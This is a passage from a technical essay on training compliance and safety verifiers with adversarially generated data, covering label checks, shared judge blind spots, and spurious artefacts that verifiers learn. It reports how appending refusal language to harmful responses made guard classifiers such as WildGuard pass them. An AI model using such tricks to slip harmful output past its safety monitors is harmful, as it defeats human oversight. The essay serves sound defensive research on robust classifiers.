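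The largest discrepancy affects another of the paper's claims, that verifiers trained on fixed data can become harmful as solvers improve. The paper cites a 7.6-point loss for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, compared with a prompting method. That loss depends on the reported average of 72.6. With the recomputed averages, ReST-MCTS is about two points better.

The science results also need independent replication. With the smallest solver, APRM scores 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS, in relative terms, on all ten sets of questions, which would be an unusually uniform improvement.

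ICML has since accepted the paper for 2026. Juneja and colleagues give no revised figures in their ICML summary, and their project page still lists the gains of 3.4 and 5.3 points. Until they publish corrected results, APRM is better evidence for how to design a checked reward than for how much the design improves a verifier.

### What a label check needs to know

If a program could decide from a response alone whether the response broke the bank's rule, the bank could use that program as its verifier. A label check therefore needs an advantage that the verifier won't have in use. APRM's check uses the original correct step. Other checks take more time, use more context or observe a text's effects.

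Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, check an invented error by its effect on the rest of the solution. Their verifier also judges steps of mathematical reasoning, and their generator corrupts correct steps. They ask a language model to finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They confirm the error only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and every attempt from the altered step fails. They chose this test because they considered language-model judges biased and manual labelling too laborious.

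In *SPC* (NeurIPS 2025), the generator receives a reward of +1 only if it makes a confirmed error that the verifier misses. The verifier's accuracy on ProcessBench, a human-labeled test set, rose from 70.8% to 77.7% during training.

The strict threshold reduces false labels but doesn't eliminate them. If an altered step is correct but confusing, and the model can still solve the problem 30% of the time, eight attempts would all fail about 6% of the time, and the check would confirm an error that doesn't exist. The check also rejects real errors from which the model sometimes recovers.

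Builders of output verifiers have several kinds of check to choose from.

| Label check | Its advantage over the verifier | Cost per text | Suitable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | A known answer or an original text to compare with | Almost nothing, once someone has written the rules | Required wording, formats, numbers and steps |
| Outcome test | The consequences of the text | Many model runs | Tasks with a result that a program can check |
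| Separate model | A longer policy document and more time to reason | One model call, or several for a vote | Rules about meaning, with clear boundary cases |
| Debate | Arguments for and against the label | At least three model calls | Rules with exceptions that are easy to overlook |
| People | Knowledge of what the policy is meant to achieve | Minutes of paid work | Any policy, but only for a limited number of texts |

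Exact rules would suit the requirement in BARRED's tests that an assistant send a set message after a user's third repeated request. If the builder scripts the conversation, a program can check for the message after the scripted third request. But exact rules would confirm only the obvious violations of the bank's rule against promising a return, so the generator would learn to write only those.

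The bank might be able to use an outcome test because its rule concerns an effect on the customer. It could show each response to several people, or to models playing customers, and ask whether the gain is certain. The bank would confirm a violation if most answered yes for the altered response and none did for the compliant original. None of these studies tested this, and models may not interpret a financial promise as real customers do.

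For most written policies, the practical choice inside the loop is a separate model, which should be stronger than the verifier and read the full policy, including its decisions on boundary cases. The bank can also show this model the compliant original beside the altered response, as APRM does with reasoning steps, so it only has to decide whether the change amounts to a promise. DuoGuard's self-rating filter is weaker because the generator rates its own output. Debate takes more compute, but Mazza and Levi's ablation suggests that it can be worth it.

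People are too slow to score every text during reinforcement learning, but they can check the selected texts between rounds. In the earlier example, they would check 140 texts instead of 1,000. If two people each spend a minute on each of the 140, the work takes less than five hours in total. As the verifier improves, there are fewer disputed texts to read, though a larger share of them will be false claims.

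The procedure in *Adversarial NLI* is a reasonable one to copy. The checkers can overrule the writer's label, and the researchers discard an example if the disagreement remains. In one example, the writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, while the passage described them as hand-to-hand weapons, in contrast with ranged ones. The writer labeled this a contradiction. One checker agreed, a second thought the passage didn't settle the question, and a third sided with the writer.

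People get labels wrong too, even when they are experts. In their analysis of APRM's failures, Juneja and colleagues discuss the series

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^{\lfloor \sqrt{n} \rfloor}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A solver applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term, and APRM accepted the argument. In their comment, the researchers correct the argument but say that the series converges conditionally, when it actually diverges. Its terms fall into blocks with the same sign, and the block sums alternate between about −2 and +2, so the running total never settles.

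### When the check shares the verifier's blind spots

A check can be highly accurate and still be useless for finding hard examples. In the earlier example, 95 of the 140 disputed texts are true violations and 45 are false claims. The bank could choose between two checks that each judge 90% of all texts correctly. One makes its mistakes independently of the verifier. The other uses a related model and repeats 80% of the verifier's mistakes.

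| | Independent check | Related check |
|---|---|---|
| True violations confirmed | 85.5 | 19 |
| False claims confirmed | 4.5 | 1 |
| False labels among the accepted texts | 5% | 5% |
| True violations among the rejected texts | 19% | 63% |

Both checks produce training data with 5% false labels, so an audit of the accepted texts wouldn't distinguish them. But the related check discards 76 of the 95 violations that would be most useful for training the verifier. If the check were part of the generator's reward, it would also penalize the generator for writing the violations it discards, so the generator would learn to avoid the verifier's real weaknesses.

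A majority vote helps less when the judges make similar mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% when they all make the same ones. The voting procedure that Ilin and colleagues used for cleaning data discards a text labelled "unsafe" whenever the judges don't recognise it as unsafe. This removes mislabelled texts, but also unsafe texts whose harm is too subtle for the judges to recognise. Using models from different developers may make their mistakes less similar, though they could still misinterpret the policy in the same way.

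The bank can detect the problem by having people label a sample of the rejected texts. In a sample of 50, it would expect about 10 true violations with the independent check and about 32 with the related one. It should put any true violations back into the training data with the correct label, since both the verifier and the check missed them.

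## How a verifier comes to detect the generator instead of the violation

A verifier can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. Suppose the bank's generator writes all the violating examples and its human advisers write all the compliant ones. A verifier could classify these examples well by learning the rule against promising a return, but it could do equally well by learning to recognise the generator's writing. A verifier that learned to recognise the writing would be useless to the bank, because the bank's assistant writes both the violations and the compliant answers.

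The artefacts that give the generator away could include a favourite phrase, a typical length or a habit of using bullet points.

### How an artefact enters the score

Suppose the generator often ends its replies with "Hope that helps!". Write c for the content of a reply and a for whether it has this sign-off. If the two are independent given the label, so that violations with the sign-off promise returns in the same ways as violations without it, Bayes' rule gives

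$$\log\frac{p(\text{violating}\mid c,a)}{p(\text{compliant}\mid c,a)} = \log\frac{p(\text{violating})}{p(\text{compliant})} + \log\frac{p(c\mid\text{violating})}{p(c\mid\text{compliant})} + \log\frac{p(a\mid\text{violating})}{p(a\mid\text{compliant})}$$

The first term depends on how many training examples each class has. The second is the evidence from the content, which the bank wants the verifier to use. The third is the evidence from the sign-off, and it is zero only if the sign-off is equally common in both classes. A generator with a strong style therefore does no harm if it writes both classes in that style.

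Suppose the two classes have equal numbers of examples, and the sign-off appears in 90% of the generated violations and 10% of the advisers' compliant replies. Suppose also that the content points to the right label four times in five. When it does, the best possible verifier gives these scores.

| Text | Odds of a violation from content | Odds from sign-off | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
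|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation with the sign-off | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.97 | Caught |
| Violation without it | 4 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.31 | Missed |
| Compliant text with the sign-off | 1 to 4 | 9 to 1 | 0.69 | Wrongly flagged |
| Compliant text without it | 1 to 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.03 | Passed |

The sign-off is stronger evidence than the content, so it determines every verdict. Judged by the training data, this is the right policy, because following the sign-off gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for following the content. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result, that relying on a spurious feature can improve a regression model's performance on data like the training data.

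The advantage disappears when the verifier is in use. If the bank's assistant adds the sign-off to 10% of its replies, whether or not they break the rule, the verifier flags 10% of violations and 10% of compliant replies, which is no better than flagging replies at random.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would recover most of the verifier's ability to detect violations from content. The verifier would then catch 82% of violations and flag 28% of compliant replies, compared with 80% and 20% for one that used the content alone. But the bank would first have to discover the problem, which would be hard because the verifier would be 90% accurate on a test set from the same two sources.

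The verifier is most likely to miss subtle violations. If the content of "You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year" favours a violation by 100 to 1, the sentence still scores 0.92 without the sign-off. Violations with weaker evidence in their content, like "you'll have your deposit", score below the threshold, and the bank set up adversarial training to catch these.

The calculation also depends on the independence assumption. Suppose the sign-off appears in half of each class overall, but in 90% of the violations about pensions and 10% of the compliant texts about them, with the proportions reversed for share funds. The last term of the equation is zero for the dataset as a whole, yet a verifier that recognises the topic can still use the sign-off to tell the classes apart. The two classes therefore have to match within each topic as well as on average.

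### Why training favours the artefact

The equation describes the best possible verifier. A real one may rely on the artefact even more, because verifiers usually learn simple features first, which slows their learning of the others.

In standard classifier training, the signal from each example is proportional to the probability the verifier assigns to the wrong label. That probability starts at about 0.5 for every example. Once the verifier has learned the sign-off and nothing else, it assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.1 for nine examples in ten and 0.9 for the tenth, an average of 0.18. The signal for learning the content is then 64% weaker than at the start. If the sign-off appeared in 99% of violations and 1% of compliant texts, it would be 96% weaker. A builder who stops training when the loss levels off may get a verifier that has learned very little about promises, and changing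 the threshold won't fix this.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes this pattern in reasoning models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models quickly learn to respond to formatting and sensitive words such as "exploit", which also occur in harmless requests. The loss falls early, and the models learn less about harmful intent.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent trained on factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and maths questions, which needed Python. The factual questions also came with a formatting cue. When the researchers added the cue to a maths question, the agent searched the web. So training a verifier with GRPO, as DynaGuard's builders did, does not by itself prevent this problem.

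### Where artefacts come from

The generator's style is the most obvious cue that a verifier can learn instead of the violation. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five leading chat models of 2024 and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier to identify which model had written a response, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also trained classifiers on altered versions of the responses to find out which features of the text made each model's style recognizable.

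| What the classifier read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original responses | 97.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

A model's style is spread over its word choice, its layout and the details it includes, so deleting a few characteristic phrases won't remove it. The style also carries over between subjects. A classifier trained to identify which of four smaller models wrote a response, using one collection of prompts, was still 92.4% accurate on responses to prompts from real users' conversations.

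Choosing a generator from the same family as the bank's assistant may not help much. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the base version of one Qwen model from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time. Instruction tuning is a much larger change than a round of DPO, but the result shows that further training can give a model a recognisable style. Sampling settings matter far less. A classifier could identify which of two sampling methods produced a response at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

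Style also passes from one model to another through training data. When the researchers trained two copies of a base model, each on responses from a different model, a classifier could distinguish the copies' output with 98.9% accuracy. If a bank trains its generator on violations written by another model, the generator will probably pick up that model's style.

Other studies have found that style identifies a text's source. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a text. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, included human writing among the sources, which is closer to the bank's situation. All of these classifiers were trained to identify the source, and a verifier meant to detect violations receives the same training signal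 if source and label coincide.

A second cause is giving the generator different prompts for the two classes. Deng and colleagues had DuoGuard's generator act as a "Toxic Prompt Creator" for one class and a "Safe Prompt Creator" for the other. The two prompts are nearly identical, which limits the damage, but only the toxic one invites explicit language, and only the safe one ends with a reminder to keep the original's tone. The bank's prompts could easily differ more. If the bank asks for "a confident reply that promises a return" and "a careful reply that doesn't", the verifier may learn to flag confidence as a violation.

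The two classes may also come from different sources. In APRM, the correct examples are reference steps from a maths dataset, and the errors come from the generator. Small edits show little of the generator's style, but any trace of it is a sign of an error. Juneja and colleagues penalise altered steps that are still correct, which may strengthen the link between the generator's style and errors, because those are the only generated steps that should be labelled "correct".

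Real data can have the same fault. DuoGuard's seed examples include legal questions from Stack Exchange and 150,000 ordinary chatbot queries, all labelled safe, and Reddit posts about suicide, all labelled unsafe. A classifier could learn that anything worded like a Stack Exchange title is safe. As precautions, Deng and colleagues deleted the "Q:" that marked one set of medical questions, and reduced the number of Reddit posts containing "kill" or "suicide" so that the classifier wouldn't depend on those words. Other differences between the sources presumably remain, and the generator can reproduce them because it is told to keep each seed's domain and tone.

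Filters meant to improve the data can also create artefacts. DuoGuard discards any generated text whose length differs from its seed's by more than 200 characters. Suppose the violating seeds are all about 600 characters long and the compliant ones about 100. The generated violations will be about 400 to 800 characters long and the compliant texts at most about 300, so a verifier could separate the classes by length alone. A check that accepts an altered text only if it is similar enough to the original can also create an artefact if the builder applies it only to violations.

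Translating only the violating examples to disguise them is another risk, because the foreign language then becomes a sign of a violation. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns against this and includes every language in both the violating and compliant classes.

### Evidence from existing verifiers

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that verifiers learn such features. It studies verifiers that read a prompt and its response and judge whether the response is harmful. Builders often get harmless training responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Refusal language then becomes a sign of harmlessness. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

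Refusal language is partly a real signal, because a response that actually refuses is usually harmless. But a response can contain refusal language and still do harm. In the bank's case, an example would be "Leave the money in for five years and you'll have your deposit, though of course I can't promise anything." If disclaimers appeared only in compliant replies during training, the verifier may pass this one.

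Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses, added refusal language without changing anything else, and counted how often a verifier's verdict changed from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they added unrelated sentences instead. They tried three versions of each addition and counted a response if any version changed the verdict.

| Verifier | Training data | Changed by refusal language | Changed by control text |
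|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | The second dataset | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | The second dataset | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful responses, but it missed more than half of those once refusal language was added. The added language barely affected the last two verifiers. Their training data includes 5,200 generated safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative. The comparison isn't controlled, because the verifiers also differ in their underlying models. Still, the control text rules out the possibility that any added sentence would have the same effect on WildGuard.

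WildGuard also separately classifies whether a response is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where refusal language changed its harm verdict, its refusal verdict stayed the same, so the error often didn't come from classifying the whole response as a refusal.

This result complicates the earlier advice to remove refusals from the texts labelled "violating". The filter should remove a reply that only declines to promise a return. But if it also removes every violation that contains a disclaimer, it creates the imbalance that Feng and colleagues found.

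The remaining evidence is weaker. *HaloGuard 1.0* states that freely generated prompts tend to be too clean and uniform, which inflates accuracy, but it presents this as a known weakness and does not measure it. Deng and colleagues attribute some false alarms in safety classifiers to shortcuts, and their own classifier's confident errors on French text fit that explanation. If a sign-off appeared in 99% of violations and 1% of compliant texts, for example, a subtle violation without it would score only 0.04. Wrong labels in the test data could also produce confident errors.

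In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, for tasks such as detecting spam and dishonesty. They had only a few real positive examples and used a language model to generate more. The generated examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

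Artefacts could explain both findings. Suppose the bank has ten real violations, only one of which has the sign-off, and gives the two classes equal weight in training. Generated violations teach the verifier about content, but each batch also makes the sign-off look more like evidence of a violation. After about 54 generated violations, a subtle real violation without the sign-off scores below 0.5. But the abstract of the probe study doesn't give a cause, and a lack of variety in the generated examples might have the same effect.

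Researchers met this problem well before they used language models to write their data. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a 2020 study by Kaushik and colleagues, who had documents revised just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on either the original or the revised documents failed on the other set. Each set evidently contained patterns that predicted its own labels but had little to do with the task.

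### Whether the contest removes artefacts

Adversarial training should arguably solve the problem by itself, because any artefact the verifier uses lowers the generator's reward. With −log p as the reward, a subtle violation earns the generator 0.03 with the sign-off and 1.18 without it, so the generator should learn to omit the sign-off. If the reward also depends on a label check, the generator's best strategy is to write violations that resemble compliant replies in every respect except the promise.

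Keeping only the examples the verifier gets wrong helps even if the generator never changes. Suppose training starts with 1,000 examples in each class, and the generator writes 1,000 more violations per round. The verifier misses the 100 without the sign-off, and only those join the training data. A subtle violation without the sign-off then scores 0.47 after one round, up from 0.31, and 0.57 after two, when the verifier catches it.

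This corrects only half of the problem. A compliant reply with the sign-off scores 0.69 both before the first round and after the second, because none of the new examples is a compliant text in the generator's style. A bank that used its generator only for violations would therefore get a verifier that still blocked good answers. To correct these false alarms, the generator has to write compliant texts too, as DuoGuard's does.

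The KL penalty also makes the fix less effective, because it penalizes the generator for changing its old style. Under Deng and colleagues' formula for an ideal generator, described earlier, the share of subtle violations that contain the sign-off depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β.

| β | Violations with the sign-off, starting from 90% |
|---|---|
| 16 | 89% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% |

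At a β of 16, the lowest value that could meet the condition in DuoGuard's convergence proof, the artefact remains almost unchanged. At 0.1, the generator overcorrects and almost never uses the sign-off, while the advisers use it in 10% of their replies. The sign-off then becomes evidence of compliance, and the generator and verifier may keep reacting to each other's changes, as Damani and colleagues' models did over the length of stories.

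A more basic limit is that adversarial training discourages only the artefacts that the verifier currently uses. The same formula implies that the relative frequency of two texts doesn't change if the verifier scores them equally. Suppose the generator drops "Hope that helps!" but still uses more bullet points than the advisers do. Nothing discourages the bullet points until the verifier starts to rely on them. Sun and colleagues found that a model can be identified from its vocabulary alone or its formatting alone, so the verifier could switch to many other artefacts in turn. Each takes at least one round to remove, and most published systems run only two or three.

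The generator can also keep the artefact because it rarely produces text without it. To teach the generator to drop the artefact, DPO needs texts with and without it from the same seed. If 90% of the generator's texts have the sign-off, 57% of sets of eight contain at least one text without it. If 99.9% have it, only 0.8% of sets do, and the generator gets almost no signal that leaving it out would help.

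*Fence* (2026) describes an adversarial setup that targets artefacts directly. Its discriminator is a language model that judges only whether a sample is real or synthetic, and explains why. Another component uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt. This can expose artefacts before a verifier starts to use them. But the real samples in *Fence* are all safe, so a generated violation may look synthetic partly because it is a violation, and the feedback could push the generator towards milder violations.

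No published study seems to have measured how far an adversarially trained verifier relies on artefacts, so the balance between these arguments is unknown, and existing results give only hints. DuoGuard did well on several public benchmarks that its generator had no part in writing, so it can't depend entirely on the generator's style. But it had about two million seed examples, and a bank with a few hundred would have much less protection. CHILLGuard's 8B model did much worse on public datasets of responses than on the test set from its own data pipeline. This could be because it learned artefacts, or because its definition of harm differed from the public datasets'.

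## Testing for artefacts and removing them

Five tests can show whether a verifier relies on artefacts. Most need both generated and human-written texts in each class. If a bank's generator wrote every violation and its advisers wrote every compliant reply, the advisers must first write some violations and the generator some compliant replies. About 200 of each is enough for testing. If the verifier catches 60% of 200 violations, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a sample of 50.

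### Predicting the source within each label

In the first test, which doesn't involve the verifier, the bank trains a small classifier to tell the generator's violations from the advisers'. It then does the same with the compliant texts. The bank keeps the two labels separate because the classifier could otherwise identify the source partly from the promises themselves.

With equal numbers of texts from each source, accuracy near 50% on new texts would mean the classifier had found no artefacts. The bank will probably see a much higher figure, since Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which model wrote a response 97% of the time. A high figure would show only that artefacts are present, and they become dangerous when the sources also contribute unequally to the two classes.

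The bank should also read the texts that the classifier identifies most confidently, because they may reveal a habit such as "Hope that helps!".

### Scoring all four combinations

The next test shows whether the verifier's verdicts differ by source. Suppose the bank scores its verifier on each combination of source and label and gets these invented results.

| | Written by the generator | Written by the advisers |
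|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 95% | 60% |
| Compliant texts flagged | 30% | 2% |

The verifier flags the generator's texts more often in both rows, which suggests a problem. If it judged only promises, and the texts were equally difficult, the two columns would be about the same.

A bank that held back part of its original training data would have only two of these cells, the generator's violations and the advisers' compliant texts. The next table shows what the bank would conclude with 500 texts per cell.

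| Test set | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's violations, advisers' compliant texts | 96.5% | 0.96 |
| Advisers' violations, generator's compliant texts | 65% | 0.63 |
| All four cells | 81% | 0.80 |

The first test set makes a badly flawed verifier look excellent. Even the third hides the pattern, so the bank should report the four rates separately. Agreement with human labels isn't enough reassurance either. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which tested language models as judges of safety, reports that the judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily more robust to artefacts.

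Differences in difficulty could produce the same table even without an artefact. The generator's violations may be more blatant than the advisers', and its compliant texts may be closer to the boundary. To check for this, the bank can compare texts of similar difficulty or use the rewriting test described below.

### Holding out a whole generator

A bank with three generators can train one verifier on texts from two of them and another on texts from all three, then test both on texts from the third. If the first verifier catches far fewer violations, or flags many more compliant texts, the verifiers are probably learning features specific to each generator. The third generator should come from a different developer, since related models may share artefacts.

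The prompts need to be held out as well. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a classifier that detects hallucinations in a response using the internal state of a model reading it. The dataset pairs each of 2,514 contexts with responses from six models, so holding out one model's responses for testing still leaves the same contexts in the training set, paired with the other five models' responses.

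When the researchers also removed the shared contexts, holding out a model changed the AUROC by only −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models. AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated response ranks above a random sound one. The small change is reassuring, but those models wrote both sound and hallucinated responses. When a generator writes only violations, its style is a much more useful cue for a classifier to learn.

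### Training on part of the input

If the earlier tests reveal a problem, the bank can look for its cause by training small classifiers on parts of the input that shouldn't determine the label.

- **Length:** With equal classes, a classifier that knows only the number of words should be right about half the time. A much higher figure means that length gives away the label.
- **First sentence:** Some replies open with a promise, so accuracy may reasonably exceed 50%. The warning sign is a classifier that does much better than a person who reads the same sentences.
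- **Response without the prompt:** "You'll earn a guaranteed 8% a year" is a violation after almost any question, so high accuracy is not necessarily a fault. The warning sign is a verifier that does no better with the prompt than without it.

The last comparison is much clearer on the pairs described earlier, which have the same response after different prompts. A classifier that is not given the prompt must label both members of a pair the same way, so it gets half of them right. If the full verifier also scores about 50% on these pairs, it is not using the prompt.

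### Rewriting both classes with one rewriter

For the final test, one language model rewrites the texts in all four cells, with the same instruction to change the wording but not the advice. The bank then scores them again. If flags on the generator's compliant texts fall from 30% to 10%, for example, the original wording probably caused much of the gap. If the gap stays the same, difficulty is a more likely explanation, but traces of the original model may also have survived the rewriting. Sun and colleagues could still identify a response's original model 91% of the time after another model had paraphrased it.

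People should check a sample of the rewrites. A cautious rewriter might turn "you'll have your deposit" into "you could have your deposit", which changes the true label.

The bank can also measure the effect of one suspected artefact, such as the sign-off, by having the rewriter remove it and comparing the verifier's scores before and after. But the rewriter may make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how much this matters for reward models, which score the quality of responses. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model disliked opening vowels.

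Their solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the vowel's true effect on this review, which is zero. For a reply y that contains the sign-off, the bank would calculate

$$\text{effect} = s(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{without}),\text{with})) - s(\text{Re}(y,\text{without}))$$

Here Re is the rewriter and s is the verifier's score. For a reply without the sign-off, the bank adds the sign-off and then removes it, and again subtracts the score without it from the score with it. The average over many replies estimates how much the verifier relies on the sign-off.

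The method assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score s adds to the effect of the sign-off. The second assumption is more plausible if s is the log-odds of a violation than if it is the probability. In the earlier example, the sign-off raised the probability of a subtle violation from 0.31 to 0.97, but the same change in log-odds would raise the probability of an obvious violation only from 0.92 to 0.999.

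Reber and colleagues also found that a reward model designed to reduce several biases had improved less on length than a simple comparison suggested. The bank should therefore repeat this test after trying a remedy. Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 for two rounds of rewriting 25,000 film reviews.

### Using one generator and prompt form for both classes

The simplest remedy for artefacts is to have the same generator write both the compliant and non-compliant examples from prompts that differ only in the requested label, so that its general style appears equally in both.

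*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its developers at first translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier then flagged even the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. They now translate both classes, generate each pair of harmful and harmless examples in a single call, and apply the same disguises, such as role-play or code formatting, to both members.

Some imbalance remains in their data. Harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English examples but only 25.4% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The odds that an example is harmful are about 2.4 times as high in English, so a classifier could treat an East Asian language as weak evidence of safety. The builders check whether translation has softened the harmful prompts but don't check the harmless ones. That could leave the harmful translations more literal. A bank should apply every filter to both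 classes unless it has a strong reason not to.

Using the same generator for both classes also doesn't stop it from writing them differently. For instance, it may use longer sentences in texts that avoid a promise. Comparing the two sources won't reveal this, but the length and first-sentence tests might, if the bank runs them on the generator's texts alone.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is the closest kind of compliant counterpart, because the two texts differ only in what makes one of them a violation.

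Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, tested a version of this on models that read a query and a response and judge the response on one criterion, such as whether it contains criminal content. For every labelled response, a language model wrote an alternative with the opposite label. A second model compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if that model chose the expected response both times. They trained the judges on single responses and on pairs, although in use a judge reads only one response.

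Average macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 87.9 to 90.4. Scores improved on all six criteria, but the one-point gain on harmful content was within the normal variation between runs. The combined training sets were nearly twice as large, and the researchers didn't try adding the same number of unpaired examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

To test whether the judge recognised correct answers, the researchers used questions that each had a correct and an incorrect answer, but they split the answers between training and testing without keeping each pair together. The judge could therefore train on one answer to a question and be tested on the other. Writing an opposite answer for a training example might even reproduce the test answer. This overlap could inflate the improvement from 94.5 to 97.7 on this criterion.

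The method does help remove artefacts. The original labels are balanced and the language model reverses each one, so it writes about as many compliant responses as violations, filling all four cells of the source-and-label table. This balance would be lost if the model refused to write violations or if the check rejected violations more often than compliant responses, so a builder should compare acceptance rates for the two labels.

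The pairs aren't always minimal. In one published example, someone asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives instructions, and the alternative refuses and offers advice on personal safety. A judge could tell these apart by recognising refusal language, the same artefact that Feng and colleagues found in existing verifiers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes similar rewrites, which it uses to train reward models, as imperfect approximations.

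The deposit pair described earlier is closer to minimal, but the bank's compliant versions need varied wording. If they all add "or less than you put in", the verifier can learn to check only for that phrase.

Evidence from images also favours pairs. In *SafetyPairs* (2025), small image classifiers generalised better from limited training data when it included images edited to reverse their safety label.

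### Several generators and the deployed model

Using several generators makes it harder for a verifier to succeed by learning one model's habits. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared guard models on responses from ten language models and found that their F1 scores varied considerably depending on which model wrote the response. The paper suggests that guards trained on responses from a wider range of models generalise better, but the guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of this.

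WildGuard, one of the guards that the paper credits with varied training data, was also the verifier that refusal language misled most often in Feng and colleagues' tests. Its varied training data didn't protect it from an artefact that many models share. Each generator should also write both compliant and non-compliant examples, because a verifier can learn three styles of violation almost as easily as one.

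Real responses from the deployed assistant have the right style, but few of them are violations, so using them all could create a worse artefact. Suppose the bank has 1,000 generated texts in each class and adds 10,000 real compliant responses and 10 real violations. The assistant's style would then be about 92 times as common among the compliant examples as among the violations. A verifier that can recognise this style would tend to pass the assistant's real violations.

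The bank can avoid this by using equal numbers of real responses in both classes, though ten violations won't be enough. It can produce more by making minimal edits to real compliant responses or, as in *CompliBench*, by running a test copy of the assistant that follows altered guidelines. The bank should collect new responses whenever it changes its assistant, because the style may change too.

### Penalising the verifier for encoding the source

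Another remedy changes the verifier's training instead of its data. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a method for making a classifier work on data from a new source. The network turns each input x into features f(x), which go to two small predictors. One, h, predicts the label, and the other, d, predicts the source. Their losses combine as

$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(f,h) - \lambda\, L_{\text{source}}(f,d)$$

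The source predictor is trained to minimise its loss, while the network learns features that increase it. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The method uses a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the source predictor's gradient by −1 during backpropagation. This resembles GAN training, except that the network changes its internal features and not the texts.

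If every violation is generated and every compliant text is human-written, this loss can't help. "Violating" and "generated" are then two names for the same set of examples. With the best possible predictors, both losses have the same value L, so the network minimises

$$L - \lambda L = (1-\lambda)L$$

When λ is below 1, the penalty only scales down the objective, and training still rewards any feature that identifies the source. When λ is above 1, training rewards destroying all information about the label, including whether the text contains a promise. No value of λ makes the network keep information about the promise and discard the sign-off, because nothing in the data distinguishes their roles.

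Even a partial overlap between source and label makes the penalty discourage good features as well as artefacts. If the generator wrote 90% of the violations and 10% of the compliant texts, for example, detecting every promise perfectly is enough to predict the source correctly 90% of the time. The bank can fix this by giving the four combinations of source and label equal weight in training, or by training a separate source predictor for each label. Both options need examples of all four combinations.

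A low score from the source predictor might also just mean that the predictor was weak. After training, the bank should freeze the verifier's features and train a new classifier to predict the source from them among examples with the same label. If the new classifier succeeds, the features still encode the source.

Two newer methods don't require the builder to list the artefacts in advance. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) trains small classifiers to detect deception and sycophancy from only a few directions in a model's internal state, which it derives by having the model adopt different personas. These classifiers generalised better across datasets than ones that used the full internal state. A bank would have to test whether similar directions capture financial promises.

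*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) instead classifies examples using models that learn to generate each class. The bank would train a language model to write both violating and compliant replies, then give each new reply the label under which the model assigns it the higher probability. Because the model has to learn the whole text, it can't learn only the sign-off. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on five image and text benchmarks whose test data differed from the training data. But a sign-off that is nine times as common in violations would still count as evidence of one, so the bank would also need to balance the data.

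### Apple's similarity filter

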